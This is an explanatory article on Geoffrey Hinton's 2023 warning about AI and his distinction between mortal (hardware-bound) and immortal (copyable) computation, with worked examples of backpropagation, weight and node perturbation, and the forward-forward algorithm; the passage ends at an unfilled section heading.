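# Hinton's mortal computation research and his argument that digital intelligence will surpass biological intelligence

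## Hinton's 2023 warning and the explanation he gave for it

Geoffrey Hinton is a computer scientist and cognitive psychologist whose research on neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, helped make present-day artificial intelligence possible. He left Google at the end of April 2023, aged 75, and announced this on 1 May, the day The New York Times published an interview with him. At about the same time, he told MIT Technology Review that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. He thought they were already very close (Hamilton, 2023, *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter than humans*) and would go well past us.

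The warning was a reversal for Hinton. He had long objected to particular uses of AI, above all autonomous weapons, but had thought little about the possibility that AI itself might end humanity. "I'd always kind of ignored the existential threat before," he said in The Spectator's *Geoffrey Hinton, the ‘godfather of AI,’ on the dangers that lie ahead*. He had also assumed for most of his career that computer models were less powerful than the brain.

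The first press accounts treated the resignation as an act of conscience. Hamilton wrote that Hinton had resigned specifically to share his concerns, and in WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI* Hinton spoke of wanting to "blow the whistle". But in June 2024 he told an oral-history interviewer for the University of Edinburgh (2024) that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn about the dangers. A year later, in an interview on the podcast The Diary of a CEO that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed, he said he had wanted to retire at 75 and was making more mistakes when he programmed. He chose the exact date so that he could talk freely at an MIT Technology Review conference. Google had encouraged him to stay and work on AI safety, but he felt that people who work for a big company censor themselves.

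These versions conflict less than they seem to. *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown's report of his talk at that conference, already gave both his age and his change of mind as reasons. His age explains why he retired, and the conference explains why he did so that week. The resignation is therefore good evidence that by spring 2023 Hinton was worried, but poor evidence of what had worried him.

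### His explanation in brief

Hinton explains the change mostly in terms of hardware. Towards the end of his time at Google, he investigated whether large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could run on analog hardware. Analog hardware computes with continuous physical quantities such as voltages and might use much less energy than a digital computer. While doing that work, he said on the podcast, he "began to really realize how much better digital is for sharing information".

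In Hinton's account, many digital computers can run exact copies of the same network. Each copy can read a different part of the internet and work out how its connection strengths should change. The copies can then average those changes, so each one benefits from what all of them have read. One person's connection strengths would be useless to another because their neurons behave and connect differently, so people have to share knowledge through sentences. Hinton estimates that a sentence contains perhaps 100 bits of information, while copies of a large model exchange trillions of bits.

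Asked on the podcast whether he had a eureka moment, Hinton answered that there was "a eureka month or two". Besides his research, he cited the release of ChatGPT, similar systems he had seen inside Google a year earlier, and PaLM, a Google model that could explain why a joke was funny. He had always regarded explaining a joke as a landmark of real understanding, and PaLM's ability to do it, together with the point about digital sharing, made him "very interested in AI safety". A web page of collected quotations, nbaradar, gives a simpler account, in which Hinton says of his change of mind, "It was because of the research I was doing at Google." The page does not identify the interview, so the podcast, which has a date and a full transcript, is the better source.

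### Hinton's career

Hinton earned a degree in experimental psychology at Cambridge in 1970 and went to Edinburgh in 1972 for a doctorate in artificial intelligence. Most researchers there thought that intelligence consisted of manipulating symbols by logical rules. His supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, had just given up on neural networks and kept trying to persuade Hinton to do the same. Hinton repeatedly promised to switch if he had nothing working in six months, but kept extending the deadline. After his doctorate he held posts at Sussex, San Diego and Carnegie Mellon before moving to the University of Toronto.

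Hinton's best-known early work concerns backpropagation, the learning procedure that nearly all large networks now use. In a 2026 interview with StarTalk, which The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, he said that the control theorists Bryson and Ho, Paul Werbos at Harvard, and a student in Finland had the idea before him. His group in San Diego showed that a network trained to predict the next word in a string could learn features that captured the meanings of words. Today's language models train on the same task at a far larger scale.

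For a long time the method gave disappointing results on real images, which Hinton now attributes to a shortage of data and computing power. In 2012 two of his students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, worked with him to develop AlexNet, a network that was very good at recognising objects in photographs, and much of the field switched to neural networks. The three formed a company and auctioned it to Google, where Hinton worked half-time from 2013 to 2023. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

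Hinton spent his career trying to find out how the brain learns, and he used digital computers to test his theories, most of which failed in simulation. It was therefore odd for him to conclude in 2023 that the simulations might be a better design than the brain.

### How a small neural network learns

Hinton usually explains neural networks with the example of one that detects birds in photographs. To simplify the example, suppose the photograph has only two pixels, a left one with brightness 1.0 and a right one with brightness 0.2. The pixels feed two intermediate neurons, A and B, which feed one output neuron, "bird". Each connection has a weight, an adjustable number that sets its strength. Each neuron is a number, which the computer calculates by multiplying every incoming number by the weight on its connection and adding up the results.

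Let the weights into A be 1 and −1. A then comes to 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. It responds when the left pixel is brighter than the right one, so it is a crude detector of edges, of the sort that Hinton describes in the first layer of his bird network. Let both weights into B be 0.5, so that B comes to 0.6 and responds to general brightness. With a weight of 0.5 from A and −0.5 from B, the output is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. (Real networks also apply a simple non-linear rule at each neuron, such as replacing negative totals with zero. Every total here is positive, so that rule would change nothing.)

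The picture shows a bird, so the right output is 1. A common measure of the error is half the square of the gap between the right output and the actual output, which here is 0.405. Learning means changing the six weights to reduce the error.

Someone who knew no mathematics could work out how to adjust the weights by experiment. They could raise the weight between A and the output from 0.50 to 0.51 and run the network again. The output would rise to 0.108 and the error would fall by about 0.007, or roughly 0.72 per unit of weight. They would then restore that weight and test the next one. Testing every weight takes six trials here, but a network with a billion weights would need a billion trials for each small correction, and it needs a great many corrections.

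Backpropagation gets the same information by calculation. Hinton compares it to a piece of elastic that pulls the output towards the right answer, with a force that then passes backwards through the network. In the example, the output is 0.9 too low, so the calculation starts from −0.9. Multiplying this by the activity of A gives −0.72 for the weight from A to the output, the same figure as in the experiment. Multiplying −0.9 by the weight itself, 0.5, gives −0.45, which measures how the error would respond to a change in A. Multiplying −0.45 by the brightness of each pixel gives the figure for each weight going into A. The same steps through B give the remaining figures.

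| Connection | Weight before | Gradient | Weight after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left pixel to A | 1.000 | −0.45 | 1.045 |
| Right pixel to A | −1.000 | −0.09 | −0.991 |
| Left pixel to B | 0.500 | 0.45 | 0.455 |
| Right pixel to B | 0.500 | 0.09 | 0.491 |
| A to "bird" | 0.500 | −0.72 | 0.572 |
| B to "bird" | −0.500 | −0.54 | −0.446 |

The six numbers in the third column are the gradient. Each is the rate at which the error would change if that weight increased slightly, so a negative number means the weight should go up. The last column shows the new weights, found by subtracting a tenth of each gradient number from the old weight. With the new weights, the same picture produces an output of about 0.24 instead of 0.10, and the error drops to about 0.29. Training repeats this over a vast number of examples, and what the network has learned by the end is stored in its weights.

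A language model learns by the same procedure. Its input is a stretch of text and its outputs are scores for the possible next words, so the right answer is the word that comes next in the text. The more wrong the model was, the more it learns. In Hinton's example, a listener learns almost nothing from hearing "chips" after "fish and", but a good deal from hearing "cucumber". He thinks people learn in roughly this way too, but he is careful about the comparison because nobody knows how a brain gets the information about whether to strengthen or weaken a given connection.

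### Digital and analog hardware

Backpropagation works on a computer because the computer has an exact record of every weight and of what every neuron does with its input. It stores each number as a pattern of bits, and a circuit only has to tell a high voltage from a low one, so slight differences between transistors do not matter. If an engineer copies the six weights above to a second digital computer and runs the same program, the output is again 0.1, and the engineer can destroy the first computer without losing the network. With large networks, machines that add numbers in a different order can produce tiny rounding differences.

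Analog hardware does the arithmetic with physics. A voltage can represent the brightness of a pixel, and how easily a component conducts can represent a weight. The current through the component is then the product of the two, and currents that meet in a wire add together. Much of the hoped-for energy saving comes from not having to fetch strings of bits from memory and push them through a multiplying circuit.

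But no two components are quite alike. Suppose that on a second analog chip the connection from A acts like a weight of 0.55 instead of 0.50, and the connection from B like −0.45 instead of −0.50. With A and B at the same levels, the output is 0.17 instead of the first chip's 0.10. A ten per cent error in each connection has changed the output by seventy per cent. A chip could still learn to work well by adjusting its weights to its own components, but those weights would suit only that chip. Hinton thinks the same is true of brains, and he calls computation that is tied to its hardware in this way mortal.

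### Two claims to keep apart

Hinton's account makes one claim about machines and another about what alarmed him, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. His argument about digital copies could be sound even if a chatbot explaining a joke was what really alarmed him. He could also have been alarmed by his research, as he says, but have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

Hinton claims that digital intelligence, his name for learned systems that run on digital computers, will surpass biological intelligence. This depends on whether copies of a system can pool their learning as efficiently as he describes, and on whether pooling it quickly makes the system more intelligent or only better informed. His forecast is less certain than the headlines of 2023 might suggest. In The Singju Post's transcript, he guesses that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at almost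 everything, is ten to twenty years off. He also says that it could take fifty, and that training on human data might somehow keep machines from becoming much smarter than humans.

Hinton says the analog research led him to this view and frightened him, but he said this in a podcast interview two years after the events, and people's memories of why they changed their minds are not especially reliable. He did not add the sharing argument to the story afterwards, since Brown reported that he told the conference in May 2023 that "whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it". But the report does not connect the argument with analog hardware, and the technology news site The Decoder attributed his change of mind to his study of Google's and OpenAI's language models. Hinton also said on the podcast that other people had recognised the risk twenty years earlier and that he had been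 slow to see it, so their writing is another possible influence.

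## Mortal and immortal computation

Hinton's argument that digital intelligence will surpass biological intelligence rests on a distinction between two kinds of computer. He explained it in April 2022 in *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought*, an episode of Theory and Practice, a podcast from Google AI and the venture-capital firm GV. An immortal computer runs a program, or a set of neural-network weights, that would run equally well on another machine. If the hardware fails, its owner can put the same weights on a replacement. A mortal computer adapts to the peculiarities of its own hardware as it learns. What it learns is useless on any other hardware, so that knowledge is lost when the hardware fails.

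A computation is immortal if someone can copy its program or weights to other hardware and the copy does the same job there. It is mortal if the learned knowledge works only on the hardware that learned it. An exact copy of the weights is not enough if it gives wrong answers on every other machine. The terms do not describe how long a machine lasts, since a mortal computer might run for eighty years and a company could quickly delete every copy of an immortal model.

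Hinton expected mortal computers to end up as pure analog hardware, but he did not use "mortal" as a synonym for "analog". He also mentioned chips that signal in brief spikes, as neurons do, and chips that work with single bits.

### How digital hardware separates software from hardware

The smallest working parts of a digital chip are logic gates, groups of a few transistors that strongly amplify their input. On a chip that represents 1 by 5 volts and 0 by 0 volts, an input of 4.6 volts produces the same output as an input of 4.9. Each gate therefore restores the signal to a full 0 or 1 before passing it on, so small errors do not build up. A signal that lost 1 per cent of its strength at each of a hundred stages would end with about 37 per cent of it in an analog circuit, but would still arrive as a full 1 in a digital circuit.

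Voltages take time to reach those extremes, so most digital chips have a clock so that the circuit uses a gate's output only after it has settled. An engineer can then describe the chip entirely in ones and zeros and ignore the transistors.

Programmers also need an instruction set, a fixed list of the operations that the chip can perform, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (Kleiner, 2024) describes the instruction set as the boundary between software and hardware. The same machine code runs on two processors that implement the same instruction set, even if they differ in size, speed and layout.

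Multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers digitally by the schoolbook method takes 256 one-bit multiplications, plus the additions that combine them, and every step uses power to switch transistors and charge wires. An analog component does the whole multiplication with a single current. Digital hardware must also be made precisely. It tolerates small differences between transistors, but a transistor that responds too weakly or too late can turn a 1 into a 0, and an ordinary program cannot work around the fault. Hinton named both requirements, "high energy and precise fabrication", in his abstract for a May 2023 lecture at Cambridge, which appears on the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) page *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023).

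### Giving up the separation

Hinton thinks some computers could avoid both drawbacks because they don't need the separation. He wrote in the Cambridge abstract that engineers designed digital computers so that people could tell them exactly what to do. A programmer who writes an instruction to add two numbers has to know that every machine will add them. But a neural network gets its weights from training, and if it is trained on the device itself, nobody has to know beforehand how each component behaves, as long as the learning procedure can adjust to it. Hinton (2023) made the same proposal in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, his abstract for a talk at MIT that November.

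The gain from mortal computation would be efficiency. According to *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024), hardware saves energy only when it computes through its natural physics instead of emulating the computation digitally. The review treats the improvements in speed, cost and power as theoretical. Hinton went further in a late 2022 talk at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, where he imagined trillions of parallel operations with the weights held in memristors. These are experimental components that can store a value as an electrical resistance. Benzon (2022) quotes a press report of the talk, in which Hinton also said that computer scientists "really don't like" the idea because it attacks one of their foundational principles.

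A drawback of mortal computers is that their owners cannot back up what the machines have learned or install it on other machines. A new machine can learn to imitate an old one's outputs, which is called distillation, but Hinton describes this process as "slow and painful". He also concedes that backpropagation, which digital hardware can use, scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

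*Hinton* (the gears to ascension, 2023), a short post on mortal computation, started a discussion on the web forum LessWrong. One commenter argued that the ability to duplicate a trained model would outweigh the saving from mortal hardware unless that hardware turned out to be several orders of magnitude cheaper. The post's pseudonymous author largely agreed, and added that mortality might not be what produces the saving. Much of the cost of present chips comes from moving data around, the author argued, so a chip that computed where it stored its weights would get most of the benefit.

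Hinton had made a similar point on the podcast, where he complained about the time that computers spend fetching weights from memory. He gave the Graphcore chip, a commercial AI processor, as an example of hardware that uses its weights in place. Because that chip is digital, some of the efficiency he wants may be available without giving up the ability to copy a model exactly. The difference in power use between immortal and mortal computers is therefore less sharp than he suggests.

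### The toaster and the root ball

Hinton's favourite application is a toaster that can hold a conversation. Its owner could talk to it about how they like their toast, what kind of bread it is, and how long the bread has been in the fridge. The toaster would need a chip that has abilities like those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, but costs $2 and runs on a few watts. Hinton had lowered the price to $1 by his NeurIPS talk, so the figure is better read as an illustration than as an engineering estimate.

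Hinton did not believe that the current approach to hardware could produce such a chip. (Phones have since begun running small language models on ordinary digital chips, but those chips cost more than two dollars.) He proposed growing chips instead of fabricating them accurately. He compared the result to the root balls of plants in identical pots, which all take the shape of the pot and grow by the same rules but have different roots inside. A manufacturer would likewise set the chip's general form and growth rules, and accept whatever wiring resulted.

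A newly grown chip would have no learned knowledge. It would need a learning procedure that can adjust a connection without any record of how that connection is built, and the resulting weights would be wrong for the chip in another toaster. Its owner would throw the chip away when it got old.

Hinton thought these machines would coexist with digital ones in the long run, with digital computers handling bank accounts and anything else where mistakes are unacceptable.

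The toaster is an awkward example, however, because the two dollars cover only making the chip. A company can train one digital model and copy it into a million toasters, but with mortal chips it would have to teach each of the million separately, to something like the level of GPT-3. Hinton did not estimate the cost of that teaching in the interview. Mortal hardware looks more attractive where each device has to learn something different anyway, or needs to learn only a little.

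### The energy comparison

Textbooks usually put the human brain's power consumption at about 20 watts. Hinton's toaster chip would use less, but "a few watts" is a target for a kind of chip that does not yet exist. The Cambridge abstract gives no figure for digital computers. Writers usually fill this gap by comparing one brain with one data centre, a poor comparison that produces a dramatic ratio.

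One problem is that watts measure a rate, so a slow, low-power machine can use more energy on a job than a fast, high-power one. If a 600-watt computer drafts a page in ten seconds and a person takes half an hour, the computer uses 6,000 joules and the person's brain uses 36,000.

A digital model can be trained once and then copied, so the energy used in training can be divided among everyone who uses the copies. A 20-watt brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in its first twenty years. A hypothetical training run of 3,500 megawatt-hours, a figure chosen to keep the sum simple, would use as much energy as a thousand such brains. If ten million people then used copies of the model, each person's share of the training energy would be 0.35 kilowatt-hours, which a brain uses in less than 18 hours. Running the model takes further energy for every answer, so the total depends on how much people ask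 of it. A thousand brains, or a thousand mortal chips, must each learn separately, even if they need to know the same things.

The comparison also tends to leave out the energy used by the data centre's cooling and by the body that keeps the brain alive. Even with all of that included, mortal hardware would probably have an advantage in a device that runs constantly and learns little. That advantage shrinks as learning takes more energy and more devices need the same knowledge.

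### Three hard cases

Hinton's definition is easiest to apply to the extremes, a laptop and a brain. An analog chip that a manufacturer has loaded with weights from a digital training run is harder to classify. In the bird detector described earlier, the second analog chip gave 0.17 instead of 0.10. If 0.17 is good enough for the job, the manufacturer can load the same weights onto another chip when this one breaks, so the knowledge is immortal even though the hardware is analog. If the chip keeps learning and corrects for its own components, only those corrections are mortal.

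It is therefore more accurate to call a body of knowledge mortal than to call a machine mortal. The line between the two can also be drawn in different places. *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming* (2023) points out that the settings of a reconfigurable chip can count either as software that runs on it or as part of the hardware. In the second case, changing the settings creates a different physical machine.

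#### Thompson's evolved circuit

Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex provided a real example in the 1990s. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes his use of a field-programmable gate array, a chip designed for digital logic whose gates and wiring an engineer can rearrange by loading a string of bits. He wanted a circuit that would distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit could use only a hundred of the chip's cells and had no clock. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, but one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond, so many people thought the task impossible.

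Thompson used a computer to evolve the circuit rather than designing it himself. The computer generated fifty random strings of 1,800 bits, loaded each one onto the real chip, played it the tones and scored the output. It then bred the next fifty from the better strings, with some random mutations, and repeated this for 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks. By about generation 4,100, the last unwanted spikes had gone from the output, and the behaviour looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

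The evolved circuit used whatever the transistors did between their two voltage extremes, since nothing had forced them to settle at either one, and did not use its gates as logic. Only 32 cells affected its performance, and a few of those had no connected path to the output. When Thompson held these few cells at a constant value, the circuit still got worse, in one case severely. He suspected that they were affecting their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. He also warmed the chip with a nearby light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening, and found that the circuit worked perfectly only across the ten-degree range of temperatures in which it had evolved.

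Thompson then loaded the same bits into a different region of the same chip, and performance fell by about 7 per cent. An exact copy of the circuit's description did not reproduce its behaviour exactly, which is why the definition needs both conditions. But most of what evolution had found still worked in the new region. Another member of the final population performed within 0.1 per cent of perfect there, and it took only another hundred generations of evolution to restore perfect performance.

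Thompson's 1997 paper does not report a test on a second chip. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, ran one with a newer model. They evolved an oscillator on one chip and loaded it onto three others of the same make. Two produced no output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. The test covered only one circuit and three chips, and the oscillator was unsteady even on the chip where it had evolved. Their simpler test, which loaded a hand-designed oscillator onto four chips, may be more informative. The oscillator's frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 megahertz, a spread of about 6 per cent between supposedly identical devices. In a clocked digital design, such a difference would not normally affect the output, because the clock allows enough time for the slowest chip.

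Thompson planned to make his circuits portable by testing every candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. He was not certain that this would succeed. If it did, the same procedure on the same type of chip would produce either mortal or immortal circuits, depending on what the experimenter rewarded.

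#### A scanned brain

The gears to ascension reports that Hinton opened a talk by claiming that mortal computation rules out brain uploading, or copying a person's mind onto a computer. The post disputes this. It grants that a structural copy of a brain that has learned to use its own errors would not behave identically, but argues that a detailed scan combined with distillation might still reproduce much of the original.

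If surgeons could somehow use the scan to impose one person's connection strengths on another person's neurons, Hinton would surely be right that the result would be useless. But a digital simulation could include the quirks of each neuron along with the strengths of its connections, so the weights would still have the hardware that suits them, in simulated form. Nobody knows how much detail this would require, or whether a scan could capture it. Hinton's conclusion therefore needs an extra premise, that no one will ever have a good enough model of the hardware.

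### Kleiner's formal definition

Johannes Kleiner, of the Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy, defines mortality by a condition on the computation itself rather than by the death of its hardware. A computation is immortal if and only if it is a "concatenation and combination" of computations from some class of reference computations, and mortal otherwise. Concatenation means carrying out the reference computations in some order, and combination means using the results of some in others. In ordinary computers, the instruction set supplies the reference computations.

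In the last step of the bird detector, for example, the computer multiplies 0.8 by 0.5, multiplies 0.6 by −0.5, and adds the results to get 0.1. The reference computations are multiplication and addition, and any machine that can do both can run this step. There is no known way to break down what Thompson's circuit does into operations like these. Listing the logical operations its cells are set to perform does not explain its behavior, because some of the cells it needs are not connected to the output.

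For Kleiner, then, software is portable because programmers write it in terms of operations that many machines share, which is a more basic reason than the use of two voltage levels. *Mortal Computation* (2023) sets a weaker condition, informally defining a computer as mortal if its software and hardware are designed together so that the machine can physically carry out certain processes of inference. But a manufacturer could design a chip and its program together and then make thousands of identical, interchangeable pairs, none of which would be mortal in Hinton's sense.

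Kleiner's condition has a gap too. Any computation is trivially a combination of itself, so if it could serve as its own reference, every computation would be immortal. His surrounding explanation rules this out by describing the reference computations as ones that a class of hardware implements, and the definition depends mostly on that requirement. He also acknowledges that the definition only says what mortal computation is not, and that nobody yet has a constructive one. Because it is all or nothing, it cannot describe a circuit that keeps 93 per cent of its performance when it moves. Kleiner needed a sharp line because he argues that if consciousness is computation, and some conscious animals cannot run programs, then consciousness must be mortal computation. A definition that allowed for degrees of mortality would be enough for Hinton's purposes.

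### Principle or cost of measurement

Kleiner distinguishes an epistemic and an ontic reading of Hinton's account. On the epistemic reading, a digital computer could in theory carry out a mortal computation, but no outside programmer knows the computation in full. On the ontic reading, a mortal computation goes beyond digital computation because it depends on properties of the hardware that no standard model of a computer contains. If the epistemic reading is right, an engineer with enough time could make any mortal computation immortal.

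Hinton's wording mostly fits the epistemic reading. He asks for a learning procedure that can exploit analog properties "without having a good model of those properties", which leaves open that someone could build a good model with enough effort. For the bird detector, two measurements would be enough to move the knowledge to the second chip. An engineer would find one connection ten per cent too strong and the other ten per cent too weak, and could bring the output back to 0.10 by setting them to 0.455 and −0.556 instead of 0.5 and −0.5.

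Each chip with a trillion connections would need its own trillion measurements, and the values would drift with temperature. Thompson's unconnected cells suggest a worse problem, because measuring each component separately would have missed their effect. Some chip designers rely on variation between chips. Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* mentions physical unclonable functions, which use manufacturing differences to identify a particular chip.

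Mortality seems to result from the practical difficulty of copying analog hardware, not from a limit in principle. One argument for a limit in principle is that noise prevents anyone from measuring or setting a continuous quantity exactly, so an analog copy can never be perfect. But noise also keeps the original from giving precisely the same response twice, and a copy has to match the original only as closely as the original matches itself. Still, something as complicated as a brain may be so hard to copy that the difference hardly matters.

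Hinton's argument about digital intelligence needs only this practical version. Copies of a digital model have to exchange what they learn repeatedly during training, and devices that needed new measurements for each exchange could not keep up. The practical version could fail if engineers learned to make analog chips that matched closely enough or calibrated themselves, because machines could then have both low power use and easy copying. People would not gain the same ability, because nobody has a way to write connection strengths into a brain.

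## Learning on analog hardware without backpropagation

A mortal computer has to learn on its own hardware, where backpropagation is hard to run. In late 2022 Hinton proposed a substitute, the forward-forward algorithm, which works well on small problems. So far neither it nor other alternatives have matched backpropagation at the scale of modern AI. This affects his larger argument because he claims that digital machines have a better way of learning, as well as that they can be copied exactly.

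### Why backpropagation needs a model of the hardware

Backpropagation calculates the gradient instead of measuring it, so it requires knowledge of what the hardware did in the forward pass. In the bird detector, the figure for neuron A was −0.9 × 0.5. On the second analog chip, where the connection from A acts like a weight of 0.55 and the output is 0.17, the figure should be −0.83 × 0.55, or about −0.457. A computer that used the intended weight of 0.5 would get −0.415, which is about 9 per cent too small in magnitude.

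An error of that size does little harm in a network with one intermediate layer. But the calculation multiplies again at every layer, so a 9 per cent shortfall at each of twenty layers would leave only about 15 per cent of the correct value. On a real chip the discrepancies would partly cancel, but nobody would know by how much. Gandhi, Gala and colleagues (2023), in *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm*, write that backpropagation requires "perfect knowledge of the forward pass", so a network trained this way can't have a component of unknown behaviour in the middle.

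Backpropagation is also hard to implement on analog hardware for practical reasons. *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms* (Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues, 2025) notes that it requires a circuit that can send signals backwards, a good deal of memory at each neuron, and a way to compute the slope of each neuron's response. The memory is especially awkward because storing the activations means converting them to digital form. According to *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (Jaiswal, Datta and Makin, 2025), the converters take up most of the chip's area and power. This removes much of the reason for using analog hardware.

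Learning does not strictly require "perfect knowledge", however. A method called feedback alignment passes the error backwards through fixed random weights instead of the network's real ones. *Scaling Forward Gradient With Local Losses* (Ren, Kornblith et al., 2022), which Hinton co-wrote, compared it with backpropagation by test error, the percentage of new examples that a trained network gets wrong. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, feedback alignment nearly matched backpropagation, with a test error of 2.8 per cent against 2.7. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, it was almost useless, with a test error of 95 per cent against 37.

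### Learning from random changes

The simplest alternative to backpropagation is to make small changes to the weights, run the network again and keep the changes that help. This needs no model of the hardware. Testing one weight at a time is too slow for a large network, so weight perturbation changes all the weights at once by small random amounts. If the error falls, each weight moves further in the direction of its random change, and if the error rises, it moves the other way. The size of the move depends on how much the error changed. Each connection needs only its own random change and the change in error, which is the same for the whole network.

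Backpropagation gave gradients of −0.72 and −0.54 for the two weights into the bird detector's output. If a trial raises both weights by 0.01, the error falls by about 0.0126, and dividing the change by 0.01 gives an estimate of −1.26 for each weight. If the trial instead raises the first weight and lowers the second by the same amount, the error falls by only 0.0018. The estimates are then −0.18 and +0.18, so the second weight moves the wrong way.

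The other two combinations of signs give the same pairs of estimates. Averaged over all four, the estimates are −0.72 and −0.54, which are the true gradients. But in any single trial, the other weight adds noise equal in size to its own gradient, so the first estimate is off by 0.54 and the second by 0.72.

In a larger network, more weights interfere with each estimate. For a layer with p inputs and q neurons, Ren and colleagues calculate that the variance of each estimate is roughly pq times the average squared gradient. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, that is a factor of a million, so the noise is typically a thousand times larger than the signal. Averaging divides the variance by the number of trials, so it would take about a million trials to bring the noise down to the size of the signal, as many as testing the weights one by one.

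Activity perturbation, also called node perturbation, reduces the noise by changing the totals of neurons instead of individual weights. In the bird detector, raising the output neuron's total by 0.01 lowers the error by about 0.009, a slope of about −0.9. Multiplying this slope by the activities arriving from A and B (0.8 and 0.6) gives the gradients for their weights, −0.72 and −0.54. One trial is enough because it perturbs only one neuron. In the larger layer, the variance drops from about a million times the squared gradient to about a thousand times. *Scalable Perturbation Learning for Online Self-Supervised Learning in Echo State Networks* (2026) derives the same pattern for echo state networks, where the added variance grows with the square of the network's size under weight perturbation and in proportion to its size under node perturbation.

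Activity perturbation has two drawbacks. It assumes that each connection multiplies its input by its weight, which an unusual analog component may not do exactly. It is also less useful for networks that apply the same few weights across an image, as many image networks do, because they can have far more activities than weights. The first layer of one network that Oripov and colleagues tested has 480 weights but 37,632 activities. Even so, *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) recommends the method for noisy devices with limited resources.

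#### How far perturbation has got

Perturbation can come close to backpropagation on easy tasks if it has enough time. Inoue (2026) reports in *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* that after ten passes through the training images, weight perturbation had a test error of 9.8 per cent and backpropagation 2.6 per cent. Weight perturbation eventually reached about 3 per cent, in a run of about 75,000 passes. These experiments come from a 2023 master's thesis, and the long-run figures are read from graphs. The results above are for a network with one intermediate layer. With five intermediate layers, weight perturbation's error after ten passes was 27 per cent, and some longer runs collapsed.

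Oripov and colleagues are more optimistic. In their simulations, perturbation matched backpropagation's accuracy in networks of up to a million weights, and the time to reach a given accuracy often fell as networks grew. Their explanation is that a network can improve by following a noisy gradient, so training doesn't have to wait for an accurate one. This is compatible with Inoue's result, because a method that needs far more trials can still be practical if an analog chip runs each trial quickly. But even small language models now have around a thousand times as many weights as the largest networks they simulated.

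On ImageNet, a harder test, activity perturbation alone left a test error of 98.8 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing. Ren and colleagues then divided the network into small parts and gave each part its own local error to reduce. One of the larger networks had about a quarter of a million of these local errors. With fewer perturbations affecting each one, the test error fell to 58.4 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for ordinary backpropagation.

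The divided network had a test error of 54.4 per cent when it was trained with exact gradients inside each part. Noise therefore accounts for only 4 points of the 22-percentage-point gap in error between perturbation and backpropagation. The other 18 points come from training the parts of the network towards separate goals.

### The forward-forward algorithm

Hinton's forward-forward algorithm also gives each layer its own goal, but it needs no error signal from the output. It replaces the forward and backward passes with two forward passes, one on positive data and one on negative data. Each layer learns to respond strongly to positive data and weakly to negative data.

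Positive data are real examples with correct labels, and negative data are examples with something wrong. For MNIST, Gandhi and colleagues wrote the label into the image by turning one of the first ten pixels, which lie in the black border, white to indicate the digit. A picture of a 7 with the pixel for 7 lit is a positive example, and the same picture with any other of the ten lit is a negative one. To tell the two apart, the network has to learn which shapes go with which labels.

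The strength of a layer's response is its goodness, the sum of the squares of its neurons' activities. The algorithm converts this into a probability that the data are positive:

probability = σ(goodness − threshold), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activities of 1 and 2, and a threshold of 3. The layer's goodness is 1² + 2² = 5, which is 2 above the threshold. The probability it assigns to the data being positive is therefore σ(2), or about 88 per cent.

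If the data are positive, the probability is 0.12 too low and the layer needs only a small correction. The gradient of the layer's own error with respect to each activity is −2 × 0.12 × the activity, or about −0.24 and −0.48 for the two neurons. With steps of a tenth of the gradient, as before, a connection that brings an input of 0.5 to the second neuron would gain about 0.024 in weight. If the data are negative, the probability is 0.88 too high, and the same connection would lose about 0.18, more than seven times as much.

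Every number in this calculation comes from the layer itself or from its input. In *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023), Ororbia and Mali extend the method to a network that also generates images, and they stress that each layer can adjust its connections independently of the others. Adjusting a layer doesn't require knowing how the later layers work, so a designer could put a component of unknown behaviour between two layers. The algorithm still assumes something about how the connections within a layer affect its activities, so it reduces the need for a model of the hardware but doesn't remove it.

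#### Normalisation and classification

The algorithm divides each layer's activities by their overall length before passing them on. Otherwise, if the first layer had learned to respond strongly to positive data, the second could get the right answer from the size of its inputs alone and would learn nothing new. For example, the length of (1, 2) is the square root of 5, about 2.24, so the next layer receives about (0.45, 0.89). The second number is still twice the first, but the squares now add up to 1, as they would for any other input. This preserves the relative activity of the neurons but removes the goodness from the next layer's input.

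A trained network can classify a new image by processing it once with each of the ten labels and choosing the label that produces the highest goodness. Gandhi and colleagues got better results by training a single extra layer to predict the label from the other layers' activities.

### Results against backpropagation

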